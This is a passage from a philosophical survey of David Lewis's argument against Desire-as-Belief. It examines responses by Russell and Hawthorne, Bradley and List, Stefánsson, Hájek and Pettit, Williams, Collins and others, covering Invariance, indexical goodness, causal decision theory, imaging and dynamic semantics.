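The proof of the Pessimistic Conclusion relies on a feature of conditionalization that Russell and Hawthorne call Commutativity. Learning A and then B leaves an agent in the same state as learning B and then A. Conditionalization also satisfies Idempotence, so updating on the same proposition twice has the same effect as updating on it once. Both properties are easy to see if we picture learning as crossing out possibilities. The order doesn't affect which possibilities are left, and crossing out the same ones again does nothing.

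Much of their paper takes Commutativity and Idempotence as postulates about updating in general, without assuming conditionalization or even numerical credences. They also prefer to think of an update as supposing something rather than learning it. For example, "It is raining and you will never learn that it is" could be true, and you can suppose that it is, but you could not learn it. The order of experiences can matter under Jeffrey's rule, but this is not a counterexample to Commutativity as they state it, because their principle is about updating on propositions, and a glimpse by candlelight does not supply a proposition to update on.

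With these two postulates they refute several principles about value that are more modest than Desire-as-Belief. One is Comparative Value, which says that if you learn that A is better than B, and neither is ruled out, you should then find A more desirable than B. Let A be that you will receive a million dollars and B that you will have a pleasant lunch. Suppose you learn A, then B, and then that A is better than B. Comparative Value requires V(A) to be greater than V(B). But you are already certain of A, so you would learn nothing from hearing it again, and V(A) is the desirability of the world as you now take it to be. The same is true of V(B), so V(A) = V(B), which contradicts Comparative Value. The principle can hold only if "A is better than B" is incompatible with A and B both being true, but a million dollars can surely be better news than a pleasant lunch even if you get both.

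Good News is even more modest. If you learn that A is good, A should be more desirable to you than something trivially true, such as 2 + 2 = 4. But if you learn both A and that A is good, A is no more news to you than 2 + 2 = 4, so the two are equally desirable. Good News therefore implies that what is good cannot be true. Anyone who held both Good News and Desire-as-Belief would have to conclude that, wherever there is room for doubt, things happen exactly when they are not good.

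According to the third principle, Exact Value, learning that the value of A is x should make V(A) equal to x. Suppose you learn that Box A contains ten dollars, that Box B contains twenty, and that you will get both. Under the principle, getting Box A has a desirability of 10 and getting Box B has a desirability of 20. But you are certain that you will get each box, so the two propositions must have the same desirability. The principle would therefore imply that you can't get both boxes if you know what they contain.

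These results rule out two easy replies. Comparative Value does not put beliefs and desires on the same numerical scale, so objecting to such a scale cannot save it. The proofs also never place "A is good" or "A is better than B" inside a longer sentence, whereas Lewis's argument against Desire-as-Belief has the agent learn "A or Å". A philosopher who denied that claims about goodness can be joined to other claims by "or" could therefore resist Lewis's proof but not these.

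The results all depend on the assumption that everything you are certain of is equally desirable. This is natural if V measures the value of news, but less natural as an account of "better". Someone who has both the million dollars and the lunch can still sensibly think that the money was better. So the results could be a reason to doubt that V captures what we mean by "better", as well as a reason to give up the principles. Russell and Hawthorne think that anyone determined to keep the principles should instead give up Commutativity for claims about value.

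The same difficulty arises for claims about probability. It seems plausible that, given "Probably A", you should be more confident of A than of not-A. But if you have learned that A is false and still give "Probably A" any credence, this principle requires you to be more than 50% confident of A given "Probably A", although you are certain that A is false. To avoid this, "Probably A" would have to imply A. Lewis had used a similar argument in 1976 against the thesis that credence in "if A, then B" equals credence in B given A.

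### The premises

Lewis took conditionalization to be much more secure than Desire-as-Belief, and argued for it in *Why Conditionalize*. Someone who plans to revise beliefs in any other way can be offered a series of bets that each look fair at the time but together guarantee a loss. For Lewis, the problem was that such people hold two contradictory opinions about the expected value of the same transaction, not that they risk being cheated.

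This argument concerns propositions that each fully describe a course of experience an agent might have, and "A or Å" is not obviously one of these. It supports the claim that an agent who learns something should conditionalize on it, but not the claim that an agent could rationally learn any proposition whatever. Williams separates these two claims and thinks Lewis's argument is most open to challenge on the second.

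The proofs in this section use the following premises between them.

- **Probability.** Credences obey the laws of probability.
- **Averaging.** Desirability obeys Jeffrey's formula and, for direct comparison with credence, has upper and lower limits.
- **Stable values.** The agent's values for fully specified situations do not change when the agent's beliefs do.
- **Invariance.** Learning A leaves V(A) unchanged. Williams derives this from conditionalization, averaging and stable values. According to Bradley and Stefánsson, the 1988 proof uses a version restricted to maximally specific propositions.
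- **Desire-as-Belief.** V(A) = C(Å) for every proposition A, including those built with "or", and in every rational state.
- **A fixed goodness proposition.** Å is the same proposition for every agent and after every change of mind.
- **Ordinary propositions about goodness.** Å has a credence, can combine with other propositions and can be part of what an agent learns.
- **Conditionalization.** A rational agent who learns E adopts the old credences given E. The 1988 proof assumes that Jeffrey's more general rule is also permissible.
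- **Closure.** If an agent is rational and gives a proposition positive credence, the state that results from conditionalizing on that proposition is rational too. This includes "A or Å". The 1988 proof makes the same assumption about Jeffrey's rule.
- **Non-triviality.** Some rational agent is uncertain both about whether A is true and about whether A is good. The argument that Ada must be indifferent also requires three mutually exclusive possibilities.
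- **Commutativity and Idempotence.** The order of updates makes no difference, and neither does repeating one. Both follow from conditionalization, but Russell and Hawthorne also use them without it, in proofs that replace Desire-as-Belief with Comparative Value, Good News or Exact Value.

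## Does learning that something is true leave its desirability unchanged?

Several critics of Lewis reject Invariance, the premise that learning A leaves V(A) unchanged. Suppose you have been hoping for a letter and it arrives. In one sense you no longer want it to arrive, because it has, but in another sense its arrival is worth as much to you as it was yesterday. Invariance fits the second sense. Without Invariance, Desire-as-Belief would not imply that A and Å are independent.

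### Lewis's defence

Learning A leaves the weights in Jeffrey's average unchanged, so it can change V(A) only if it changes the value of at least one fully specified possibility. Lewis argued that it cannot change any of these values.

Lewis's possibilities are specific about everything relevant, including what is good. Someone who comes to believe that animal suffering matters will think worse of a world full of factory farms, even if she has learned nothing new about the farms. On Lewis's account, she moves credence from worlds in which animal suffering doesn't matter to worlds in which it does, and the value of each world stays the same. His claim would look wrong if a full specification covered only physical facts, because she would then value the same world differently.

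Lewis gives an example, quoted by Bradley and Stefánsson, in which pain is the only good and everyone is about to suffer excruciating pain for ever. He says that this would be good. He doesn't believe that pain is good, so he gives the possibility almost no credence. But in judging its value he has to accept what it specifies about goodness, just as he would have to accept what it specifies about the weather.

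Bradley and Stefánsson grant that an agent who supposes that A is good to degree 0.7 should assign A a desirability of 0.7 on that supposition. They doubt that any possibility could settle every question about goodness. For example, a possibility that settles whether we will be in pain and whether pain is good also makes it true that it is good for us to be in pain. Beliefs might affect how desirable that further proposition is. To prevent this, the possibility must also settle whether it is good that pain is good, and so on. The series ends only if the possibility includes a statement of how good it is itself.

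They find such self-describing propositions implausible and think that nobody who believes in goodness has to accept them. You can believe that rain tomorrow would be good without believing there is a further fact about whether it would be good for rain to be good.

This weakens Lewis's reason for saying that a believer in Desire-as-Belief must hold the values of worlds fixed, but it does not show that those values vary. Schwarz assumes that an agent has "basic values", one number for each possible world, which stay the same when the agent learns something. Invariance then follows by arithmetic, whether the numbers come from facts about goodness or from the agent's tastes.

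### Separating facts from values

Bradley and List take a different approach, in which Desire-as-Belief and Invariance can both be true. They treat each possible world as a pair made up of a factual state, which settles all the physical facts, and an evaluative state, which settles what is good or what ought to be done. They then require the credence in each world to be the product of the credences in its two states.

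Suppose a town may ban cars from its market square. If quiet matters more than parking, the ban would be good and leaving the cars there would be bad. If parking matters more, the reverse is true. An agent has a credence of 0.25 that the ban will happen and 0.8 that quiet matters more. Multiplying gives the four credences in the table.

| | Quiet matters more (0.8) | Parking matters more (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
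| Ban (0.25) | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| No ban (0.75) | 0.6 | 0.15 |

Let the two worlds in which the town does the good thing have a value of 1 and the other two a value of 0. If A is the proposition that the ban happens, then Å is the left-hand column, which has a credence of 0.8. The desirability of A is the share of the top row's credence that lies in a good world, 0.2/0.25 = 0.8. So V(A) = C(Å). For "no ban", both figures are 0.2.

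When the agent learns that the ban will happen, the bottom row disappears and the entries in the top row grow to 0.8 and 0.2. Both V(A) and C(Å) are still 0.8. A rumour that only raised the credence in the ban to 0.9 would change the size of the rows but leave the column totals the same. Desire-as-Belief, Invariance and Independence therefore all hold, and news about the facts alone cannot make any of them fail. The agent can be uncertain about both the ban and its merits, so this isn't one of Lewis's trivial cases.

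Lewis derived his contradiction by having the agent learn "not both A and Å". This proposition rules out only the case in which A is both true and good, so it concerns facts and values at once. Bradley and List guarantee their result only when the agent learns a factual proposition. They think it natural that learning a mixed proposition should change how an agent assesses one part in the light of the other.

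One objection is that, on many ethical theories, two worlds with the same physical facts must also be alike in what is good, so some cells in the table describe impossible worlds. Bradley and List reply that we don't know which ethical theory is correct. For someone unsure whether quiet matters more than parking, both columns remain open, even if one is impossible. This seems right for credences, which have to cover whatever the agent cannot rule out.

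The construction has a more serious limit. Price's nephew cares only about money, so he has no doubts about values. He will inherit from Aunt Agatha only if she dies in a healthy economy. Suppose he thinks that, if she dies, the economy is as likely to be healthy as not. The desirability of her death is then 0.5, and it rises to 1 if he learns that the economy is healthy. That news is purely factual, so under the product rule it cannot change his credence in any purely evaluative proposition. Therefore, his credence in such a proposition cannot always match his desire for her death.

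The difficulty is that "Aunt Agatha dies" can be true in factual states that differ in value. Bradley and List say in a footnote that the least objectionable version of Desire-as-Belief applies only to propositions that settle every fact. That version allows for doubt about what matters. But people who wonder whether a new job or bridge would be good are often unsure about its consequences, and this version does not equate their desire for it with a belief that it is good.

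### Is Lewis's argument valid only where it is unsound?

Bradley and List agree with Lewis that the following claims cannot all be true.

- The desire for A always equals the belief that A is good.
- Learning that A is true never changes the desire for A.
- A and Å are sometimes correlated, either now or after the agent learns something.

They don't think this should worry anyone, because nobody would plausibly assert all three claims. A Humean rejects the claim about desire and belief. A believer in Desire-as-Belief can use their construction and deny the correlations, or can accept the correlations and reject Invariance.

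Bradley and List conclude that Lewis's argument is "valid only in cases in which it is unsound". The contradiction follows only if A and Å are sometimes correlated. In those cases, they think Invariance loses its appeal, because an agent who learns A also learns something about whether A is good.

But V(A) already takes that information into account. Before John arrives at a party, for example, the desirability of his coming already reflects his good mood, because Jeffrey's formula uses credences given that he comes. His arrival raises the probability of a good party, but not the probability of a good party given that he comes. A correlation alone is therefore no reason to reject Invariance. For Invariance to fail, something must also change the values of fully specified worlds or the scale on which we measure them.

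Bradley and List give an example in which they think the values of worlds do change. Suppose that performance in a decathlon decides how good an athlete is, and that we are poor sprinters but good high-jumpers. We would prefer worlds in which jumping counts for more than sprinting. If we learned that we would do well in the 100 metres, we might instead prefer worlds in which sprinting counts for more.

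We can describe this case without changing the value of any world. Let a world be worth 1 if the event we do well in is the one that counts, and 0 otherwise. "Sprinting counts for more" is true in some worlds where we sprint well and in some where we don't. When we learn that we will sprint well, we give more weight to the worlds where we do, so the proposition becomes more desirable. Beliefs about facts can therefore change our preferences about standards, which Lewis could accept.

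### The desirability of a tautology

Stefánsson's *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* (2014) argues that Invariance is inconsistent with Jeffrey's own theory, although Jeffrey accepted a thesis that implies it. The argument turns on tautologies, propositions that are bound to be true, such as "the ban will happen or it won't". As Bradley and Stefánsson set it out, Jeffrey's formula gives, for any proposition B,

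V(tautology) = C(B) × V(B) + C(not-B) × V(not-B).

Jeffrey gave the tautology a constant desirability, by convention zero, because hearing something that was bound to be true is no news. As the agent becomes more confident of B, C(not-B) shrinks towards zero and the last term vanishes. V(B) must therefore approach V(tautology), and the two are equal once the agent is certain of B. Most propositions differ in desirability from a tautology before we learn them, so learning them changes their desirability. The argument works even if B is a fully specified world, so it also applies to the restricted form of Invariance in Lewis's 1988 proof.

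In the next table, which uses the market square example, the agent's credence in the ban rises while the credence that quiet matters more stays at 0.8. The second and third columns keep the values of the four worlds fixed at 1 and 0. The last two columns show desirability relative to the tautology, calculated by subtracting the tautology's desirability from the other figures.

| Credence in the ban | Tautology, worlds fixed | Ban, worlds fixed | Ban, tautology at 0 | No ban, tautology at 0 |
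|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.8 | 0.45 | −0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.8 | 0.06 | −0.54 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | undefined |

Several ordinary ideas about desire fit the last two columns. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that if you are almost certain to survive the day, learning that you will is barely worth hearing, but learning that you won't would be devastating. In Plato's *Symposium*, Socrates says that people desire only what they do not already have. Economists often measure desire by what a person would give up to make something true, which should be little or nothing if it is already true.

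When the agent is certain of the ban, the ban and the tautology are equally desirable on both ways of measuring. If the tautology's desirability is set at zero, the ban's desirability falls to zero. If the values of the worlds are held fixed instead, the tautology's desirability rises from 0.35 to 0.8, because a tautology's desirability is the value the agent expects from the world as a whole, and the agent now expects a better world.

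A believer in Desire-as-Belief has a particular reason to let the tautology move. Campbell, who accepts Invariance and thinks Lewis's mistake lies elsewhere, considers the proposition H, that a good state of affairs obtains. It is trivially true that it would be good if H were true, and trivially false that it would be good if H were false. Desire-as-Belief therefore gives H a desirability of 1 and its negation a desirability of 0. Putting these into the formula for the tautology gives

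V(tautology) = C(H) × 1 + C(not-H) × 0 = C(H).

The tautology's desirability thus equals the agent's confidence that things are good, and any good news can change that value. In the market square, C(H) starts at 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.35, which matches the first row of the table. Bradley and Stefánsson mention reinterpreting Jeffrey's measure so that the tautology's desirability can vary, but do not pursue the idea.

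Campbell's derivation assumes that there is a proposition that H is good. Bradley and List could reject this step, because their construction provides goodness propositions only for factual propositions, and H is not factual. But their construction leads to the same conclusion in a different way. When the agent learns of the ban, the product rule keeps C(Å) at 0.8, so Desire-as-Belief requires V(A) to be 0.8 as well. The agent is now certain of A, so the tautology must also have a desirability of 0.8, although it began at 0.35.

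### Joyce's case for keeping the value of what is known

The decision theorist James Joyce has argued for letting events keep a positive or negative desirability when we know or suppose that they will occur. Bradley (2022), in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, replies to him and describes their disagreement as one between an absolute and a relative measure. On Joyce's absolute measure, the desirability of B on the supposition that A is the desirability of the whole situation in which both are true. Bradley's relative measure subtracts what A contributes:

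V(B given A) = V(A and B) − V(A).

If B is A itself, the relative measure gives V(A) − V(A) = 0, so anything we suppose to be true becomes neutral. The absolute measure gives V(A), as Invariance requires.

Joyce thinks we need the absolute measure to explain how people choose. In his example, you can go birding or surfing, and a friend may bring either binoculars or a wetsuit. Suppose, with invented figures, that birding is worth 9 with binoculars and 3 without, that surfing is worth 8 with a wetsuit and 2 without, and that your friend is equally likely to bring either, whatever you choose. The expected value of the world is then 6 on the supposition that you go birding and 5 on the supposition that you go surfing. These figures are the desirabilities of the tautology under the two suppositions, and for Joyce, choosing well means comparing them. A measure that resets the tautology to zero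 under every supposition would give 0 both times, so it could not rank the two options.

Bradley agrees that you should go birding but denies that you need to compare anything across suppositions. The figures 9, 3, 8 and 2 are all desirabilities from your present point of view. You can average them for each choice, weighting by the probabilities that choice would give to the friend's behaviour, and compare birding with surfing directly. He also finds it odd that Joyce uses an absolute measure for desirability but keeps the ordinary, relative one for probability, on which getting wet can be probable given rain even if rain itself is improbable.

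Bradley's reply shows that the relative measure doesn't prevent anyone from choosing well. But his calculation relies on keeping the values of the four outcomes on a single scale while you think about them, which also makes Invariance true. He accepts that both measures are of interest.

Schwarz doubts that our ordinary idea of desirability favours either measure. He describes an argument by Bradley in which two independent things are worth $5 each to you, and $10 together. If you suppose that you already have one, you should pay $5 for the other, as the relative measure implies, not $10. But if we ask how happy you would be to learn that you had the second, supposing that you had the first, the natural answer is the value of having both, $10.

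### A movable zero and a fixed scale

For Schwarz, the disagreement about Invariance is therefore a matter of scaling, a point he credits to a 1977 paper by Jeffrey. We can measure the height of a hilltop from sea level or from wherever we are standing. As we climb, the height measured from where we stand falls to zero, but the hill gets no lower. Similarly, we can either keep the values of worlds fixed and let the tautology's value change, or keep the tautology's value fixed and shift the value of every world by the same amount. Schwarz recommends staying on the old scale, which makes Invariance true, but he regards this as good practice rather than a discovery about desire.

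Bradley and Stefánsson accept much of this. They say that Invariance fails in Jeffrey's framework because of how it sets its scale, and that the order of worlds from best to worst need not change when beliefs do. They use this point to answer a worry they find raised indirectly in papers by Ruth Weintraub (2007) and Daskal (2010). If there are objective facts about goodness, a rational belief about how good something is should not depend on how likely it is to happen. Learning that a rescue is almost certain, for example, gives us no reason to think it would be less good.

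Weintraub and Daskal think Lewis started from a formulation of anti-Humeanism that a sensible anti-Humean would not accept. Their complaint is easy to understand given the fixed-tautology measure, which gives the difference A would make relative to what the agent already expects. There is no obvious reason why a belief about the goodness of A should match that difference. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that an objectivist should care about the order of worlds, which stays the same, and should treat the numbers as a way of representing that order, as we do with numbers for length or temperature. They admit that this will not persuade someone who thinks the numbers are basic.

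The reply works for desirability on its own, where the choice of zero may be a convention. But Desire-as-Belief also equates desirability with a credence, and the zero of credences is fixed. If we shift every desirability by 0.45, either the credences in the goodness propositions must shift too or the equation fails.

Suppose the tautology's desirability stays fixed at, say, 0.35. After the agent learns any proposition A, V(A) is 0.35. Desire-as-Belief still applies, so the agent's credence that A is good must also be 0.35. Hence C(Å given A) = 0.35 for every A that the agent might learn. Someone who learned that a flood had destroyed the town would have to be exactly as confident that this was good as someone with the same starting credences who learned that the flood had missed it. Rejecting Invariance in this way blocks Lewis's proof but gives the simple thesis this absurd consequence.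 Bradley and Stefánsson reject the simple thesis because of a separate counterexample, and the versions they defend allow the content of a goodness proposition to change.

Keeping the values of worlds fixed avoids that result but makes Invariance true, so Lewis's proof applies again. Both scales also make everything the agent is certain of equally desirable, and no choice of zero can change this. Russell and Hawthorne used this feature against more modest principles. Suppose a woman learns that her father has recovered from an illness and that someone has stolen her car. Desire-as-Belief then requires her to be as confident that the theft is good as she is that her father's recovery is good, which refutes the simple thesis without assuming Invariance.

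Bradley and List's restricted thesis avoids this problem because two complete factual states cannot both be true. The unrestricted thesis could avoid it only if "the theft is good" did not mean that the theft is good in itself. If it meant that things are good overall, given that the theft happened, the woman could reasonably have the same credence in that as in the corresponding claim about her father's recovery.

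## Can the identity be saved by changing what "good", "desire" or "learning" means?

Giving up Invariance did not save the simple thesis, but a defender can change other assumptions in Lewis's proof. The proof assumes that "the bridge would be good" expresses the same proposition before and after the agent learns something. It also assumes that Jeffrey's formula measures desire and that the agent can learn any proposition that has positive credence.

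### Letting "good" change its meaning

Hájek and Pettit suggest that "good" may be indexical, like "here", which stands for different places when people in different places say it. The meaning of "good" would then depend partly on the credences and desires of the person using it. In Lewis's version of the thesis, each A has one Å such that V(A) = C(Å) in every rational state. In their version, Indexical Desire-as-Belief, for every rational state and every A there is an Å such that V(A) = C(Å), but Å can differ between states.

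This blocks the proof. When the agent learns that the council will build the bridge, conditionalization gives the new credence in the old goodness proposition, C(Å given A). But the indexical thesis equates the new desire with the new credence in whatever is now the goodness proposition, which may no longer be Å. So it no longer follows that C(Å given A) = C(Å). Similarly, learning "A or Å" raised the credence in the old Å from 0.4 to 0.571 and left V(A) at 0.4. The indexical thesis requires only that "the bridge would be good" now expresses some proposition with a credence of 0.4.

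Lewis anticipated this reply and said that "no anti-Humean should celebrate such an easy victory". He objected that a freely chosen Å need not have anything to do with goodness. Hájek and Pettit answer that an easy victory still counts. They add that it isn't always easy, because an agent with a limited range of credences may have none that equals V(A). In the bridge example, for instance, every proposition we can build from A and Å has a credence of 0, 0.286, 0.429, 0.571, 0.714 or 1 after the news, so we would have to bring in something else, such as a spinner, to get 0.4.

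Their more serious answer is that some established theories of value already make Å vary, and do so for a reason. According to the subjectivism G. E. Moore described, "it is good that P" means "I approve of P". In James Dreier's speaker-relativism, it means that P meets the relevant standards, which may be the speaker's own. Expressivists say that calling something good expresses approval. Hájek and Pettit argue that this comes very close to subjectivism, because people who sincerely call something good must believe that they approve of it.

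The identity could also be stated in terms of "right" instead of "good". Consequentialists hold that the right act is the one that can be expected to do the most good. Some think this expectation should be based on the agent's own credences, and on that view what is right for an agent changes as those credences change. The same is true of theories that forbid certain acts whatever their consequences, since someone determined never to harm anyone must still judge how likely each act is to cause harm. What is "rational", in the decision-theoretic sense, depends even more obviously on the agent's credences.

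These theories make Å vary, but they don't make the credence in Å match the desire. Suppose a woman works out that, by her own lights, taking the train has an expected value of 0.6 and driving 0.5. If "right" means best by her own lights, she is certain that taking the train is right and that driving isn't, so her credences are 1 and 0 while her desires are 0.6 and 0.5. Subjectivism has the same problem, because someone who knows she mildly approves of the bridge is certain that she approves of it, even though her desire for it is mild. A thesis about rightness also wouldn't cover the desire for good weather, since only acts can be right.

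We could say that A is good, for an agent, to the degree that she desires it. An agent who knows her own desires would then have matching beliefs about goodness, but only because those beliefs are about her desires. Hájek and Pettit accept that such a link may be consistent with the spirit of Hume's view, since he was surely thinking of beliefs about a world independent of our desires.

People don't always know their own desires, either. Russell and Hawthorne describe a painting that is either a real Rembrandt, worth 15, or an excellent forgery, worth 5. If it is real, you can rule out a forgery, so you value it at 15. If it is a forgery, you can't tell which it is, so you value it at 10, the average. In that second case, you think you are equally likely to value it at 15 or at 10, so your best estimate of your own valuation is 12.5, but you actually value it at 10.

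They use this case against contextualist versions of the principles about value that they had refuted. On one such version, if you learn that something's value to you is 10, you should then value it at 10. But if you learn that you value the painting at 10, you can infer that it is a forgery, and you should then value it at 5. These versions also lack the appeal of the originals, because it is hard to see why you should keep your old valuation once you know more.

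The indexical reply also makes disagreement hard to explain. If one councillor says that the bridge would be good and another says that it wouldn't, they seem to contradict each other. For a subjectivist, the first reports approval and the second reports a lack of it, so both can be right. Lewis objected to an indexical account of "if" on the same grounds, asking how people could disagree about a conditional or change their minds about it. Hájek and Pettit reply that people assume that others' minds work like their own, so a difference in approval suggests that someone has gone wrong. Their reply is most convincing for "right". If the councillors value the same things but recommend different acts, one of them probably lacks information that the other has.

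That explains why the councillors should keep talking, but not what they disagree about. It helps less with one person's change of mind. In the bridge example, the agent has become more confident of the old proposition Å, which is exactly what "the bridge would be good" used to mean, but wants the bridge no more than before. So the indexical reply saves the equation, but it gives the belief in goodness no fixed content, and whatever the agent used to believe about goodness can lose its connection with desire.

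### Measuring desire by what A would bring about

V(A) is the value an agent expects on the supposition that A is in fact true. Causal decision theory instead uses the supposition that A were made true. Williams illustrates the difference with the Kennedy assassination. If Oswald didn't in fact shoot Kennedy, someone else did. But if Oswald hadn't shot him, Kennedy would probably have survived.

The two suppositions can favour different choices. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or take it together with a second box containing a thousand dollars. A very accurate predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if she predicted that you would take it alone. Taking just the closed box is good news, because it suggests that the million is there. But your choice can't change what is already in the box, so causal decision theorists take both.

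Lewis applied causal decision theory to choice but not to desire. He imagined an action that would serve your ends but would also be evidence of some dreadful and inescapable misfortune. He says that you should perform it, because you can't affect the misfortune, but that you don't desire to perform it, because you want good news.

Byrne and Hájek think an anti-Humean can escape the proof by adopting a version of causal decision theory. According to Williams, they object to separating what is desirable from what is worth choosing. Williams himself finds it odd that someone could want A all things considered, be able to bring it about, and yet rationally refrain. But he notes that if you woke up the day after facing Newcomb's problem and had forgotten what you did, you would probably hope you had taken one box.

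Collins (1996), in *Supposition and Choice*, suspects that the ordinary idea of desire doesn't settle whether news value is the right measure of it, since people who share that idea disagree so stubbornly about Newcomb's problem. If Collins is right, Lewis cannot assume the news-value measure in an argument meant to refute anti-Humeanism by logic alone.

The causal measure affects the fourth line of Lewis's proof, which relies on Invariance. In Price's example, a nephew will inherit a fortune only if his Aunt Agatha dies in a healthy economy. Suppose his credence that the economy is healthy is 0.3 and would rise to 0.5 if he learned that she had died, and that her death is worth 1 to him in a healthy economy and 0 in a recession. Then V(A) is 0.5. But her death would not affect the economy, so the causal desirability of her death, U(A), is 0.3. When he learns that she has died, V(A) stays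 at 0.5, but U(A) rises to 0.5.

The identity holds here if we use U. By his standards, her death would be good if and only if the economy is healthy, so we can let Å be the proposition that the economy is healthy. Then U(A) = C(Å) both before and after the news, even though A is evidence for Å.

Williams argues that this success doesn't generalise. One standard form of causal decision theory uses dependency hypotheses, which are rival accounts of how the things an agent cares about depend on what the agent does. U(A) is the average of A's value under each hypothesis, weighted by the agent's credence in the hypotheses. If the agent is certain of one hypothesis, U(A) equals V(A), so invariance holds and Lewis's original proof works again. Learning "A or Å" doesn't help, because the agent remains certain of the hypothesis.

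The nephew avoids this because once he knows the state of the economy, he also knows whether her death would be good. The proof needs someone who knows how everything depends on A but is still unsure whether A would be good. That is possible if some outcomes depend on chance.

Williams also rebuilds the proof for a version that uses objective chances directly, weighting each outcome by the chance it would have given A. He replaces learning A with supposing that A were true.

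1. Supposing A twice has the same effect as supposing it once, so U(A) is the same before and after the agent supposes A.
2. If the identity holds in both states, the credence in Å on the supposition that A must equal C(Å).
3. For an agent who knows all the chances, this means that the chance of Å given A equals the chance of Å.
4. The same must hold if the chances are the old ones conditionalized on "A or Å". But, as the bridge example showed for credences, this raises the chance of Å without changing the chance of Å given A.

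A defender could say that no world has the chances described in the last step, but then the identity of desire with belief would depend on which chances are possible, which would be strange.

### Nearest worlds and the devil's game

One form of causal decision theory avoids the contradiction by replacing conditionalization on A with a procedure called imaging. Collins explains both with a picture, borrowed from Bas van Fraassen, in which an agent's credence is mud spread over a table and each point on the table is a possible world. To conditionalize on A, we wipe away all the mud outside the region where A is true. To image on A, we slide that mud to the nearest points inside the region, so each world's credence goes to the most similar world where A is true.

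Collins proves that desire computed by imaging satisfies Desire-as-Belief. Suppose that every world is either good, with a value of 1, or not, with a value of 0, and that every world has exactly one nearest world in which A is true. Imaging on A moves each world's credence to its nearest A-world, and the desirability of A is the total credence that ends up in good worlds. This equals the original credence in the worlds whose nearest A-world is good. Å, the proposition that things would be good if A were true, is true in exactly those worlds, so U(A) = C(Å). Å is the same proposition whatever the agent believes, so the equation still holds whatever evidence the agent learns.

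He concludes that we need two ways of revising beliefs. We update by conditionalization when we receive information, and we suppose by imaging when we work out what would happen if something were true. On this view, Lewis was wrong to calculate desire by conditionalization.

Williams agrees that the imaging version is consistent but thinks imaging is a bad guide to action. In his devil's game, you toss a fair coin many times. If every toss lands heads, you go to hell. Otherwise you get two sweets, and if you refuse to play you get one. Lewis and Williams have defended theories of counterfactuals on which, if you don't play, it is simply true that the coin wouldn't have landed heads every time. The nearest world in which you play is then one in which you get two sweets, so imaging gives no weight to hell.

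With invented numbers, suppose there are forty tosses and hell is as bad as losing ten trillion sweets. The chance of forty heads is about one in 1.1 trillion, so the expected value of playing is about 2 − 9.1 = −7.1 sweets. Under imaging, the value of playing is 2 sweets, which favours playing. Williams adds that, in examples due to John Hawthorne, imaging can give no weight to an outcome that is more likely than not.

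He expects similar trouble whenever imaging departs from the chances, not only under these theories of counterfactuals. Dividing each world's credence among several nearest worlds would give hell some weight. But the proof that U(A) = C(Å) requires all of a world's credence to go to one place, so this repair would remove the reason for using imaging. A defender also can't easily say that imaging measures desire but not what to choose, because the link between desire and choice was the main reason for using a causal measure. The surviving version therefore has a fixed goodness proposition, but its measure of desire can ignore known risks.

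### Restricting what an agent can learn

Williams questions Lewis's assumption that an agent can learn any proposition, because reason may require beliefs about goodness to match desires. If so, conditionalizing on some propositions would leave an agent irrational, and no agent could learn one of them and nothing else. He doubts, for example, that we can learn a plain fact such as A without changing any of our views about what is good.

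The restriction has to be severe. If an agent can still learn A by itself, Desire-as-Belief and Invariance require A and Å to be independent, so the credence that neither is true must equal C(not-A) × C(not-Å). Someone certain of "A or Å" has zero credence that neither is true, so one of those factors must be zero. In the bridge example, the agent could believe the friend only by becoming certain that the council will build the bridge or certain that it would be good. It would be irrational to believe the friend and leave both questions open, though most people would do that.

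A defender could avoid this by denying that the agent can learn A and nothing else. But then someone who hears that the council has approved the bridge can't just conditionalize on that news, and we need to know what else they should do. Williams regards this as the more interesting problem and leaves it for other work.

He also mentions a suggestion by Andrew McGonigal that changes the agent's concepts instead. On this view, an agent who conditionalizes on "A or Å" can still be perfectly rational, but no longer has the full concept of goodness, because having that concept requires being motivated by one's beliefs about goodness. The agent still uses the word "good", and may even refer to the same proposition. This lets people learn freely, but someone could then lose the concept of goodness by hearing an ordinary remark about a bridge.

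### Making the order of learning matter

Russell and Hawthorne consider giving up Commutativity and Idempotence, the assumptions about order and repetition behind their theorems. Both hold if learning consists of eliminating possibilities. But in dynamic semantics, an approach to meaning from linguistics and philosophy, a sentence's meaning is a rule for changing a state of information, and such rules needn't work by eliminating possibilities. They compare this to a recipe, where adding eggs before baking has a very different result from adding them afterwards.

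The simplest example is "might". "It might be raining" tests whether a state leaves rain open. If it does, the state doesn't change. Otherwise, the state becomes absurd. So you can accept that it might be raining and then learn that it isn't, but not in the reverse order. Repetition can matter too. You can accept "It might be raining and it isn't" once, if you take its parts in order, but not a second time, because you have already ruled out rain.

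"A is better than B" can also be treated as a test, which a state passes if V(A) is greater than V(B). Suppose a prize is equally likely to be worth 5, 10 or 15. Let A be the claim that it is worth 10, and B the claim that it is worth 5 or 15. Both have a desirability of 10, so the state fails the test. If you then learn that the prize isn't worth 15, the desirability of B falls to 5, and the state passes. A sentence you had ruled out is now acceptable, which could never happen if learning only eliminated possibilities.

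This model satisfies Comparative Value, the principle about learning that A is better than B. In the proof against that principle, you learn this when you are already certain of both A and B. That step fails in the dynamic model, because A and B are equally desirable once you are certain of both. Russell and Hawthorne think that giving up Commutativity is the only real option for people who want to keep such principles in their original form.

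They present their tests as bare-bones models and don't claim that the tests are realistic. The models also have a serious drawback as accounts of learning, because a test either leaves you as you were or reduces you to absurdity. A friend who tells you that one job is better than another can therefore never teach you anything. Desire-as-Belief also needs a degree of belief that A is good, but a state can only pass or fail a test. So the dynamic proposal might save some of the more modest principles, but it doesn't yet give C(Å) a meaning that would save Lewis's equation.

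### Desire as belief without the equation

Some versions of the view that desires are beliefs don't use decision theory. Gregory (2017), in *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, defends the view that to want to do something is to believe that you have a reason to do it, where a reason is anything that counts in favour of the act. If someone offers you a spare plane ticket to China, you decide whether you want it by thinking about the sights, the food and the weather. Gregory explains this by saying that the desire is a belief about such reasons, so evidence about them affects it directly.

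A common objection to treating desires as beliefs is that we should change our beliefs to fit the world but change the world to fit our desires. Gregory replies that one state can play both roles. For example, the same state can represent it as true that you have a reason to read a book and represent reading the book as something to make true. Weakness of will doesn't refute the view either. A smoker who thinks she has good reason to stop but keeps smoking does want to stop, but she isn't motivated enough to do it.

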